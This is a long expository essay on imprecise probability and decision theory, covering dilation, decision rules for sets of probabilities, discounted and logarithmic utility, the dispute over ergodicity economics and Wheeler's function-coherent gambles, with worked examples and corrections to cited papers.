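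A called-off price is a commitment made now, not a commitment to hold certain prices later. In his tutorial, Wheeler allows an agent to use L(f | G) as either a called-off price or a later price, but says that the theory does not require it to update this way. Coherence at one moment therefore doesn't determine how opinions should change. The argument against Dempster's rule applies to an agent that has already planned its future prices, as the prisoner had.

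### Dilation and the price of not knowing

The generalized Bayes rule still allows dilation, in which an interval widens whatever the agent learns. *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015), by Pedersen and Wheeler, works through an example with a fair coin and an unrelated event whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Let that event be heads on a mystery coin, and let θ be its probability. Since the tosses are independent, the joint probabilities are:

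| | Mystery coin heads | Mystery coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin heads | θ/2 | (1 − θ)/2 |
| Fair coin tails | θ/2 | (1 − θ)/2 |

The coins match if both land heads or both land tails. This has probability θ/2 + (1 − θ)/2, which is 1/2 for every θ.

Now the agent sees the fair coin land heads. A bet on a match at price μ, called off unless the fair coin lands heads, has an expected value of (θ − μ)/2. This is lowest at θ = 0.1, where it equals zero if μ = 0.1, so the buying price for a match drops from 0.50 to 0.10. The selling price likewise rises to 0.90. If the fair coin had landed tails, a match would have required tails on the mystery coin, and the probability of that, 1 − θ, has the same range as θ. Either way, the agent's probability for a match goes from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

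Pedersen and Wheeler explain this the same way Wheeler explained White's coin. The agent has not ruled out dependence between the fair coin and the match. If θ is 0.9, heads on the fair coin makes a match more likely, and if θ is 0.1, it makes a match less likely. With a single precise probability, we could check for dependence by seeing whether one event changes the probability of the other. *Demystifying Dilation* shows that this test is unreliable for sets of probabilities, where one event can be irrelevant to a second even though the second is relevant to the first.

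Part of this account is easy to verify, because any distribution that gives a match a probability of 1/2 overall but 0.1 after heads must make heads and a match negatively correlated. It has been harder to state exactly when dilation occurs. Nielsen and Stewart found counterexamples to the conditions that Pedersen and Wheeler gave in 2014 and 2015, and presented them in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. The diagnosis of the coin example does not depend on those conditions.

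Pedersen and Wheeler also distinguish proper dilation, where the model accurately represents what the agent knows about how the events are related, from improper dilation, where it doesn't. An agent that knows one event is irrelevant to another should build this into its set of distributions, and doing so can prevent dilation. The dilation of the match seems proper, since the set contains exactly the distributions that the description of the coins allows.

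An agent that ranks its options by their lowest expected value, a rule known as Γ-maximin, may pay to avoid information that causes dilation. Suppose someone offers this agent a 1-euro bet on a match for 40 cents. Before seeing the fair coin, the agent expects to gain 10 cents and accepts. After seeing it, the lowest expected payoff is 10 cents, which is 30 cents less than the price, so the agent declines. Because the agent can foresee this, it values choosing now at 10 cents and choosing later at nothing, and would pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking at the coin.

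This conflicts with the principle, which the statistician I. J. Good defended in 1967, that an agent should never turn down free, relevant information before a decision. Pedersen and Wheeler find that the conflict depends on the decision rule. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Under this rule, the agent may refuse the information but never has to. If the agent then chooses among the permitted options by maximising expected value under the least informative distribution, it always respects the value of free information.

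In the coin example, the least informative distribution presumably sets θ to 1/2. The agent then still values a match at 50 cents after the toss and buys the bet. An agent with a precise probability of 1/2 would do the same. The repair works by bringing back a precise probability at the moment of choice, which Elga thought imprecise probabilities were meant to avoid.

Wheeler is less troubled by the conflict, because having information can also hurt a player in a game. In George Akerlof's 1970 study of used cars, buyers know that the seller can tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay a good-car price for any of them. This example shows that Good's principle has exceptions, but the seller loses because other people react to what he knows, whereas the Γ-maximin agent loses because of how it will choose later.

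### Can an agent learn from total ignorance?

In their rejoinder, *Let's Be Imprecise in Order to Be Precise* (2021), Gong and Meng concede that Wheeler was "entirely correct" that they had missed the theory of lower previsions. But they point out that he still prefers the generalized Bayes rule, which has a flaw they consider as serious as incoherence. An agent that starts with no opinion, a state they call a "fatal attraction", can never form one, however much evidence it gathers.

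Suppose an agent has no idea whether a patient has a disease, so its probability for the disease ranges from 0 to 1. A test that is right 99% of the time comes back positive. The credal set includes one distribution that assigns the disease probability 0 and another that assigns it probability 1. Conditioning cannot change either value, so the interval is still 0 to 1 after one positive test or twenty.

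The result is very sensitive to the endpoints. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99 instead, one positive test raises the lower probability to 0.50 and another raises it to 0.99. An agent can therefore learn if it excludes the extremes, but then it has some opinion before seeing any evidence. Wheeler's tutorial correctly notes that nothing prohibits an agent from updating a vacuous model, but in a case like this updating achieves nothing unless the agent also adds a new judgment.

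The standard answer is to start from near-ignorance, as in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996. For a coin, the model uses a set of prior distributions for the chance of heads. Each prior counts as s imaginary tosses, of which a share t landed heads, and t can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. After n heads in N real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss runs from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

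This interval is 0 to 1 before any tosses. With s = 2, it runs from 0.67 to 0.83 after 8 heads in 10 tosses, and from 0.78 to 0.80 after 80 heads in 100. Gong and Meng's theorem covers only evidence with a positive lower probability. It doesn't apply here because the lower probability of heads on the first toss is zero, since t can be as close to zero as we like.

This has two drawbacks. Someone must choose s, which determines how quickly the agent learns, and the agent is totally ignorant only about single tosses. With s = 2, it initially gives a probability of at most 1/3 to the first two tosses differing, whereas a totally ignorant agent would allow any probability up to 1.

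The model also relies on the agent observing each toss without error. Suppose the agent instead hears each result from a witness who is wrong 1% of the time. A report of heads then has a lower probability of 0.01, because the witness might report heads by mistake even if heads is almost impossible. Since this lower probability is positive, the theorem applies again, and the interval for the next toss stays at 0 to 1 however many reports the agent hears.

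Gong and Meng's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. An agent that uses this rule cannot be coherent, completely ignorant and able to learn from fallible evidence all at once. We might want an agent to have all three properties, but the conflict between them does not make the theory inconsistent. Gong and Meng conclude that no rule removes the need for judgment, and that the emphasis on coherence is itself a choice.

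### Choosing among several options

Wheeler responds to dilation by keeping the generalized Bayes rule and choosing a suitable decision rule. Different decision rules can lead to sharply different choices, as in an example from Teddy Seidenfeld. An event E has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent may take a 1-euro bet on E, a 1-euro bet against E, or a guaranteed 40 cents.

| Option | Expected value if P(E) = 0.3 | Expected value if P(E) = 0.7 | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
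|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | 0.30 | 0.70 | Rejected | Permitted | Permitted |
| Bet against E | 0.70 | 0.30 | Rejected | Permitted | Permitted |
| Certain 40 cents | 0.40 | 0.40 | Chosen | Rejected | Permitted |

Under Γ-maximin, the agent takes the certain 40 cents because the expected value of each bet could be as low as 30 cents. E-admissibility excludes the 40 cents because it is never the best option. Whatever the probability of E, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 50 cents.

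Maximality compares options in pairs and rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. The bet on E is worse than 40 cents if the probability of E is below 0.4, and the bet against E is worse than 40 cents if that probability is above 0.6. Neither bet is better than 40 cents under every distribution, so maximality rejects none of the three options.

Tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take has an expected value of 50 cents under every distribution. If the agent has this option, maximality rejects the 40 cents, and a Γ-maximin agent switches to the coin toss. Walley showed that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options whenever every mixture is available, so their disagreement depends partly on whether the agent can randomise and commit to the result.

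With a precise probability, comparing options in pairs is enough to find the best one. Seidenfeld's example shows that this fails for imprecise probabilities, so theorists describe an agent by a choice function, which takes a whole menu of options and returns those the agent does not reject. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010) call a choice function coherent when the options it permits are exactly those that are E-admissible under some fixed set of probabilities. Adding options to a menu therefore never makes a rejected option acceptable.

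Choice functions can distinguish between agents who have the same buying and selling prices. Suppose one agent considers every probability of E from 0.3 to 0.7 possible, while another considers only the two values 0.3 and 0.7. Their prices for every gamble on E are the same. Suppose each must choose between a bet that pays $1 if E occurs, a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, and a certain 55 cents. The first agent may take the 55 cents, since it is the best option when the probability is near 1/2. The second must reject it, because at either probability one of the bets is worth 70 cents.

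De Bock and de Cooman (2019) build choice functions from desirable gambles instead. Wheeler notes that an ordinary set of desirable gambles cannot express "or". Their extension lets an agent judge that at least one gamble in a group is desirable without identifying which. In Seidenfeld's example, rejecting the 40 cents requires the agent to judge that exchanging it for the bet on E or exchanging it for the bet against E is desirable, without being committed to either exchange.

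This gives a common language for decision rules but does not select one. Wheeler admits there is "no single decision rule that is unequivocally best". He also sees "a kernel of truth" in the complaint that he has only moved the difficulty from updating to choosing.

### Artificial agents that prepare for the worst

Some recent work on artificial agents adopts worst-case choice. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is for agents whose models cannot contain an exact description of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy 2025) studies an agent whose models assign a convex set of outcome distributions to each action. An adversary may choose a different distribution from that set in every round. The agent's reward is compared with the maximin value, the highest expected reward that a single action can guarantee under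 a true model. In the paper's two main cases, the agent's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall approaches zero. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent that maximises its lowest expected value. When it updates, it carries forward the value of the outcomes that did not occur. In the coin example, this would keep the agent buying the bet on a match, because a bias that hurts the bet after heads would have helped it after tails.

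In one experiment, the option with the higher reward sometimes carried a rare loss of 1,000. When almost all the simulated worlds had this trap, a Bayesian agent that wrongly gave it a 1% probability had a median shortfall of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When almost all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's guarantee also covers only the possibilities included in its model.

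## Relaxing linear utility: discounted and repeated gambles

The prices and decision rules described so far rest on the scaling and combination axioms, which assume linear utility. An agent who accepts a gamble must therefore accept it at a thousand times the stake. In *Discounting Desirable Gambles*, Wheeler (2021) asks how much of the theory holds without this assumption.

In his running example, a fair coin raises a person's wealth by 50% if it lands heads and cuts it by 40% if it lands tails. The expected gain is 5%, so a person with linear utility accepts. Someone who values wealth by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, refuses, because the expected change in the logarithm is ½ ln(1.5 × 0.6), or ½ ln 0.9, which is negative. If they stake only a quarter of their wealth, their total wealth is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9. The product of these factors, 1.0125, is above 1,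 so they accept. The full gamble is four times the quarter-stake gamble, so scaling fails. Combination fails too, since four quarter stakes on the same toss add up to the full stake.

Wheeler thinks the case for linear utility is weak. De Finetti defended it only for small stakes, conceding that larger ones are different. Walley measured rewards in lottery tickets, and Wheeler objects that this merely restates the assumption. That slightly understates Walley's argument, because ten extra tickets always add the same amount to the chance of winning, so anyone who maximises expected utility values tickets linearly, however they feel about money. But most gambles pay money, and Walley's argument gives no reason to accept scaling for those.

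### A utility function with an adjustable curve

Wheeler replaces linear utility with a family of functions that he calls discounted utility. For positive x and a discount rate α of at least 0 and less than 1,

u(x, α) = (x^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α).

The discount here depends on the size of the payoff, not on how long it is delayed. Because the function is undefined for losses, x stands for the agent's total wealth after the gamble.

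| α | Utility of 100 | The coin gamble at full stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Accepted |
| 0.25 | 41.8 | Accepted |
| 0.5 | 19 | Rejected |
| Approaching 1 | 5.6 | Rejected |

The formula equals economists' standard function for constant relative risk aversion (the same attitude to a given percentage gamble at every level of wealth), plus 1. Its limit as α approaches 1 is therefore ln x + 1. Wheeler gives the limit as ln x, which ranks rewards identically. At α = 0.5 the formula is 2√x − 1, which ranks wealth the same way as the square-root utility of Gabriel Cramer, a contemporary of Bernoulli. Wheeler approximates Cramer's function with an α that varies with x, which is unnecessary if only the ranking matters.

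His more conservative proposal, additive discounting, converts rewards into utilities and keeps the cone of desirable gambles. For an agent with wealth 1 and α = 0.5, the coin gamble changes utility by +0.449 on heads and −0.451 on tails. The agent can add and scale these changes as before and convert the results back into money. Consistency checks still work, and so does natural extension, which derives what the agent's judgments imply.

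Wheeler admits that α has no clear operational definition in this setting. This matters because the agent accepts the full-stake gamble if α is below about 0.49 and rejects it if α is higher. He suggests that a range of values may be easier to justify than a single one. Economists would estimate α from a person's choices between gambles with known probabilities. That might work here, but it would require probabilities before any betting prices, which reverses de Finetti's order.

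Wheeler also warns that changing the currency is not a harmless rescaling under discounted utility, but the problem is smaller than it sounds. Converting both the gamble and the agent's wealth from euros to cents multiplies x^(1−α) by the same number in every state, so the agent still prefers the same gambles to its current wealth.

### When gains and losses multiply

The other proposal in the 2021 paper, which Wheeler calls "a radical departure", gives up the combination axiom for gambles that an agent plays repeatedly. Suppose someone stakes €100 on two tosses of the coin and leaves everything in after the first. The four equally likely results are €225, €90, €90 and €36. Their mean is €110.25, or growth of 5% a round. But three of the four results leave the player poorer.

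The gap widens with time. After 30 rounds from a stake of 1, the mean is 1.05^30, about 4.3. A typical path has 15 heads and 15 tails and ends at 0.9^15, about 0.21. Only 29% of players finish ahead, and about 10% reach the mean. The economist Roger Farmer explains in *The Peters Paradox* (2020) that the largest possible gain grows fast enough to outweigh all the likelier losses. Here, 30 heads in a row would turn €1 into almost €192,000. (Wheeler's own figures, 4.12 and 0.22, are the values after 29 rounds.)

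A process is ergodic when its average over one long run approaches its expected value. The player's wealth is not ergodic, since its mean rises while almost every individual path eventually falls. The logarithm of each round's growth factor is ergodic. Its long-run average approaches ½ ln 0.9, so wealth shrinks by about 5% a round over a long run. Wheeler uses "the dogma of ergodicity" to mean the habit of presuming that the long-run average and the expected value agree without specifying how.

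He describes the rising curve, 1.05^t, as the result of additive dynamics and the falling one as the result of multiplicative dynamics. "Additive" is the wrong name because the 1.05^t curve is the mean of the multiplicative process itself, so the two curves summarise the same process in different ways. If the player staked a fixed €1 every round, the mean gain would be 5 cents a round, and expected wealth after 30 rounds would be €2.50. Wheeler uses the better labels "expectation value" and "most probable value" in *Function-Coherent Gambles*, an undated set of seminar slides.

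In this setting, α can be tied to the size of a portfolio. Suppose the player averages the results of N independent copies of the gamble. This average behaves like a typical path when N is small and like the mean when N is large enough. Wheeler proposes to simulate the portfolio and fit α to the results, so that a small portfolio gets an α near 1 and a larger one gets a lower α. The agent then maximises the expected rate of change in discounted utility. Wheeler estimates that for the mean to be a good guide over T rounds, N must be at least on the order of e^T, which is about 10^43 for 100 rounds and far more than any real portfolio contains. He doesn't report a fitted value of α for any portfolio.

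No winnings move between these copies. A player who split their wealth equally among three independent coins, and did so again after every round, would already gain about 1.6% a round on a typical path. The right α therefore depends on how the agent manages the portfolio as well as on its size.

Uncertainty about the coin matters much more than uncertainty about N. After 100 rounds with a fair coin, the mean is about 10^4 times the typical result. Wheeler also considers a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. He says that the typical result at 0.3 and the mean at 0.7 differ by a factor of about 10^11, but the factor is about 10^19, since the mean is 1.23^100 and the typical result is 1.5^30 × 0.6^70. The typical results at 0.3 and 0.7 differ by a factor of about 10^16. The correction strengthens his conclusion that, when payoffs multiply from round to round, it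 matters a great deal whether "one-half" expresses knowledge of the coin or ignorance about it.

### The quarrel over ergodicity economics

Wheeler's treatment of repeated gambles draws on ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity indiscriminately, and that many puzzles in economics disappear once this is corrected. On his account, someone may refuse the coin gamble because of how wealth grows over time, without having any special attitude to risk.

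Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility makes no such assumption. It weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, even for a single choice that nobody will repeat, and its standard justifications do not mention averages over time. They also argue that growth rates can be a bad guide. Suppose a person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds:

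- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000.

Almost everyone would choose Process B, which leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, over Process A, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Yet B has the lower growth rate, because its rare disaster reduces wealth by an average of 20 powers of ten per round.

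A defender of growth rates can answer that they describe the long run, in which B's disaster is nearly certain. But people do not live that long, and they also need to spend money along the way, for instance while raising children, as Doctor and colleagues point out. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, under which A is also the better choice. Expected utility theory avoids this objection only because it allows other utility functions.

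*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda 2023) shows how close the two approaches are in a standard investment problem. Suppose shares return five percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20%. An investor who maximises growth puts 0.05/0.2², or 125%, of their wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor who maximises expected utility divides that percentage by their coefficient of risk aversion, so one with a coefficient of 2 puts in 62.5%. The approaches agree when the coefficient is 1. Wheeler's α is this coefficient and cannot exceed 1, so his family of functions cannot describe an investor more cautious than the growth maximiser.

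Toda calls the programme pseudoscience because, he argues, it has produced almost nothing testable, and he doubts that it can be used to work out how people should save and spend over a lifetime. The charge is too strong, since he admits that the 125% rule is a testable prediction. In 2023 Matthew Ford and John Kay objected instead that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) called this a misunderstanding in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, and Ford and Kay maintained their criticism in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*. The coin gamble may explain why the two sides fail to address each other's points, since over many rounds the average growth rate becomes almost certain while the range of plausible final wealth keeps widening.

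Wheeler sets the rhetoric aside and rightly holds that the logarithm captures a real feature of multiplicative processes. He also says that an agent who aims to maximise wealth must choose α from facts about the gamble and not from its own appetite for risk. But a player who knows the dynamics perfectly must still decide whether to maximise the mean or the typical result. The facts about the gamble do not settle that choice, so the economists have the better argument on this point.

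### Function-coherent gambles

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, returns to the conservative proposal and gives it its own axioms. Let u be a continuous, strictly increasing utility function with u(0) = 0, where 0 is the status quo. A set D of acceptable gambles is function-coherent when it meets three conditions:

- **Avoid losses.** If f loses in every state, f is not in D.
- **Monotonicity.** If g is in D and f pays at least as much as g in every state, f is in D.
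- **u-convexity.** If f and g are in D, so is u⁻¹(λu(f) + μu(g)), for any non-negative λ and μ for which it is defined.

Only one of the original four axioms, avoiding loss, is kept directly, in a weaker form that excludes only gambles that lose in every state. If D is not empty, accepting partial gain follows from the other conditions, because setting λ and μ to zero puts the status quo in D and monotonicity then adds every gamble that never loses.

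Scaling and combination still hold for utilities but no longer for money. With logarithmic utility, halving the coin gamble on the utility scale produces a gain or a loss of about 22.5%, which the agent rejects, as it rejects the original gamble. Halving the stake instead produces a gain of 25% or a loss of 20%, to which the agent is indifferent. Wheeler offers discounted utility as an example of an admissible u, but it is not zero at the status quo unless the utility of the agent's current wealth is subtracted.

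The paper's main result is a representation theorem. If the set of accepted utilities is closed and has an interior, then there is a linear function ℓ such that the agent accepts f exactly when ℓ(u(f)) ≥ 0. Wheeler takes u to encode the agent's preferences and ℓ its beliefs. If ℓ is the expectation under some probability, the agent accepts exactly those gambles whose expected utility is not negative.

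As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose there are two states, utility is linear, and an agent accepts only gambles that never lose. This vacuous set satisfies the three axioms and both extra conditions, but no single ℓ can represent it. If ℓ gives weight to both states, some gambles that gain a lot in one state and lose a little in the other also pass the test. If ℓ gives a state no weight, a gamble can lose any amount in that state and still pass. The separation argument behind the theorem shows only that every accepted gamble passes the test, not that every gamble that passes is accepted.

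The error matters because a single ℓ would remove the imprecision the theory is meant to describe. In the soup-can example, the buying and selling prices for heads came from two different distributions. The natural fix is to use a set of functions ℓ and have the agent accept a gamble only if every function in the set gives it a non-negative value. This restores the gap between the two prices and keeps the curved utility.

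### Rewards that come later

Much of the paper applies the axioms to delayed rewards. An agent values a reward x after a delay t at u(D(t)x), where D(t) is a discount factor that shrinks with time. Under exponential discounting, D(t) falls by the same proportion each year, so the agent's preference between two delayed rewards never changes merely because both have come closer. Hyperbolic discounting uses D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

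Wheeler takes k = 0.5. An investment manager then prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a year, because the later sum is worth only $800 today. If both payments are delayed by five years, the $1,000 is worth about $286 today and the $1,200 is worth $300, so the preference reverses. His example uses logarithmic utility, but any increasing u gives the same preferences.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting separates a bias towards the present from long-run impatience. It multiplies every delayed reward by a fixed factor β and then by δ for each period of delay. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a month, a household prefers $100 now to $120 next month, because the delayed $120 is worth about $80 now. It also prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12, because β reduces both by the same proportion.

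The paper gives the same treatment to discounting that varies with the size of the reward or the state of the economy. Its example for size contains an error. By the paper's formula, $15 in a month is worth $10.37 today, not $8.62. The agent should therefore wait for the $15 instead of taking $10 now, so the example doesn't show the supposed contrast with larger sums.

Wheeler concludes that such behaviour can be rational within each period. The axioms allow it because they apply to one date at a time and hold under any positive discount factor. But they do not require choices at different dates to be consistent with each other. Suppose the manager owns a claim to $1,000 in five years and pays a small fee to exchange it for $1,200 in six years. Five years later, the manager pays another fee to swap back, and ends up with the original $1,000 minus two fees. The framework can describe hyperbolic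 discounting, but it does not show that an agent should discount this way.

### Sequences and other nonlinear theories

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, extends the axioms to repeated gambles. If f and g are proportional changes in wealth, always above −1, the new axiom requires an agent who accepts both to accept

f ⊕ g = (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1.

A gain of 10% followed by one of 20% gives a total gain of 32%, because growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. The agent accepts a gamble when its expected logarithmic growth is not negative, again under a single probability. For an agent with utility ln(1 + x), the new axiom is u-convexity with λ and μ equal to 1, so what looked like a radical departure in 2021 amounts to a change of scale.

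The paper applies the operation state by state, so the choice of states matters. If the only states are heads and tails, combining the coin gamble with itself gives a gain of 125% or a loss of 64%, as if one toss settled both rounds. To represent two tosses, each state must be a sequence of two results. The combination then also includes the two mixed sequences, each of which loses 10%.

Wheeler says the logarithm is the only transformation with all the properties he wants. His theorems do not prove this, but a standard argument does. If the utility of two compounded returns must always equal the sum of their separate utilities, then u((1 + f)(1 + g) − 1) = u(f) + u(g), and the only continuous increasing solutions are positive multiples of ln(1 + x).

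Wheeler also generalises the operation to u⁻¹(u(f) + u(g)) for other utility functions, provided that the sum of two possible utilities is always a possible utility. One of his examples, the exponential utility 1 − e^(−x), breaks this condition. Its values are always below 1, but the utilities of two rewards of 1 add up to about 1.26.

A portfolio example in the same paper is meant to show a volatile strategy with a higher average return growing less over five periods than a steadier one. But multiplying out the returns gives growth factors of 1.207 for the volatile strategy and 1.205 for the steady one, so the volatile strategy still grows slightly more. The example does show the intended effect, in that volatility narrows the gap.

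Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) had already relaxed linearity more broadly in *Nonlinear desirability theory*. They keep the requirements to accept partial gains and avoid partial losses, but replace scaling and combination with a general closure operator. This is any rule for deriving further acceptable gambles that keeps the original ones, never loses a derived gamble when the starting set grows, and adds nothing new when applied a second time. Their first example used the operation u⁻¹(u(f) + u(g)) three years before Wheeler's papers, neither of which cites theirs.

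Their theory is more general because it does not require a utility function and need not separate an agent's beliefs from its values. They use this to address the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions that many people make in a way no utility function can reconcile with expected utility theory. An agent with a fixed u and a single ℓ of the kind Wheeler describes still evaluates gambles by expected utility, so it cannot make the choices Allais described.
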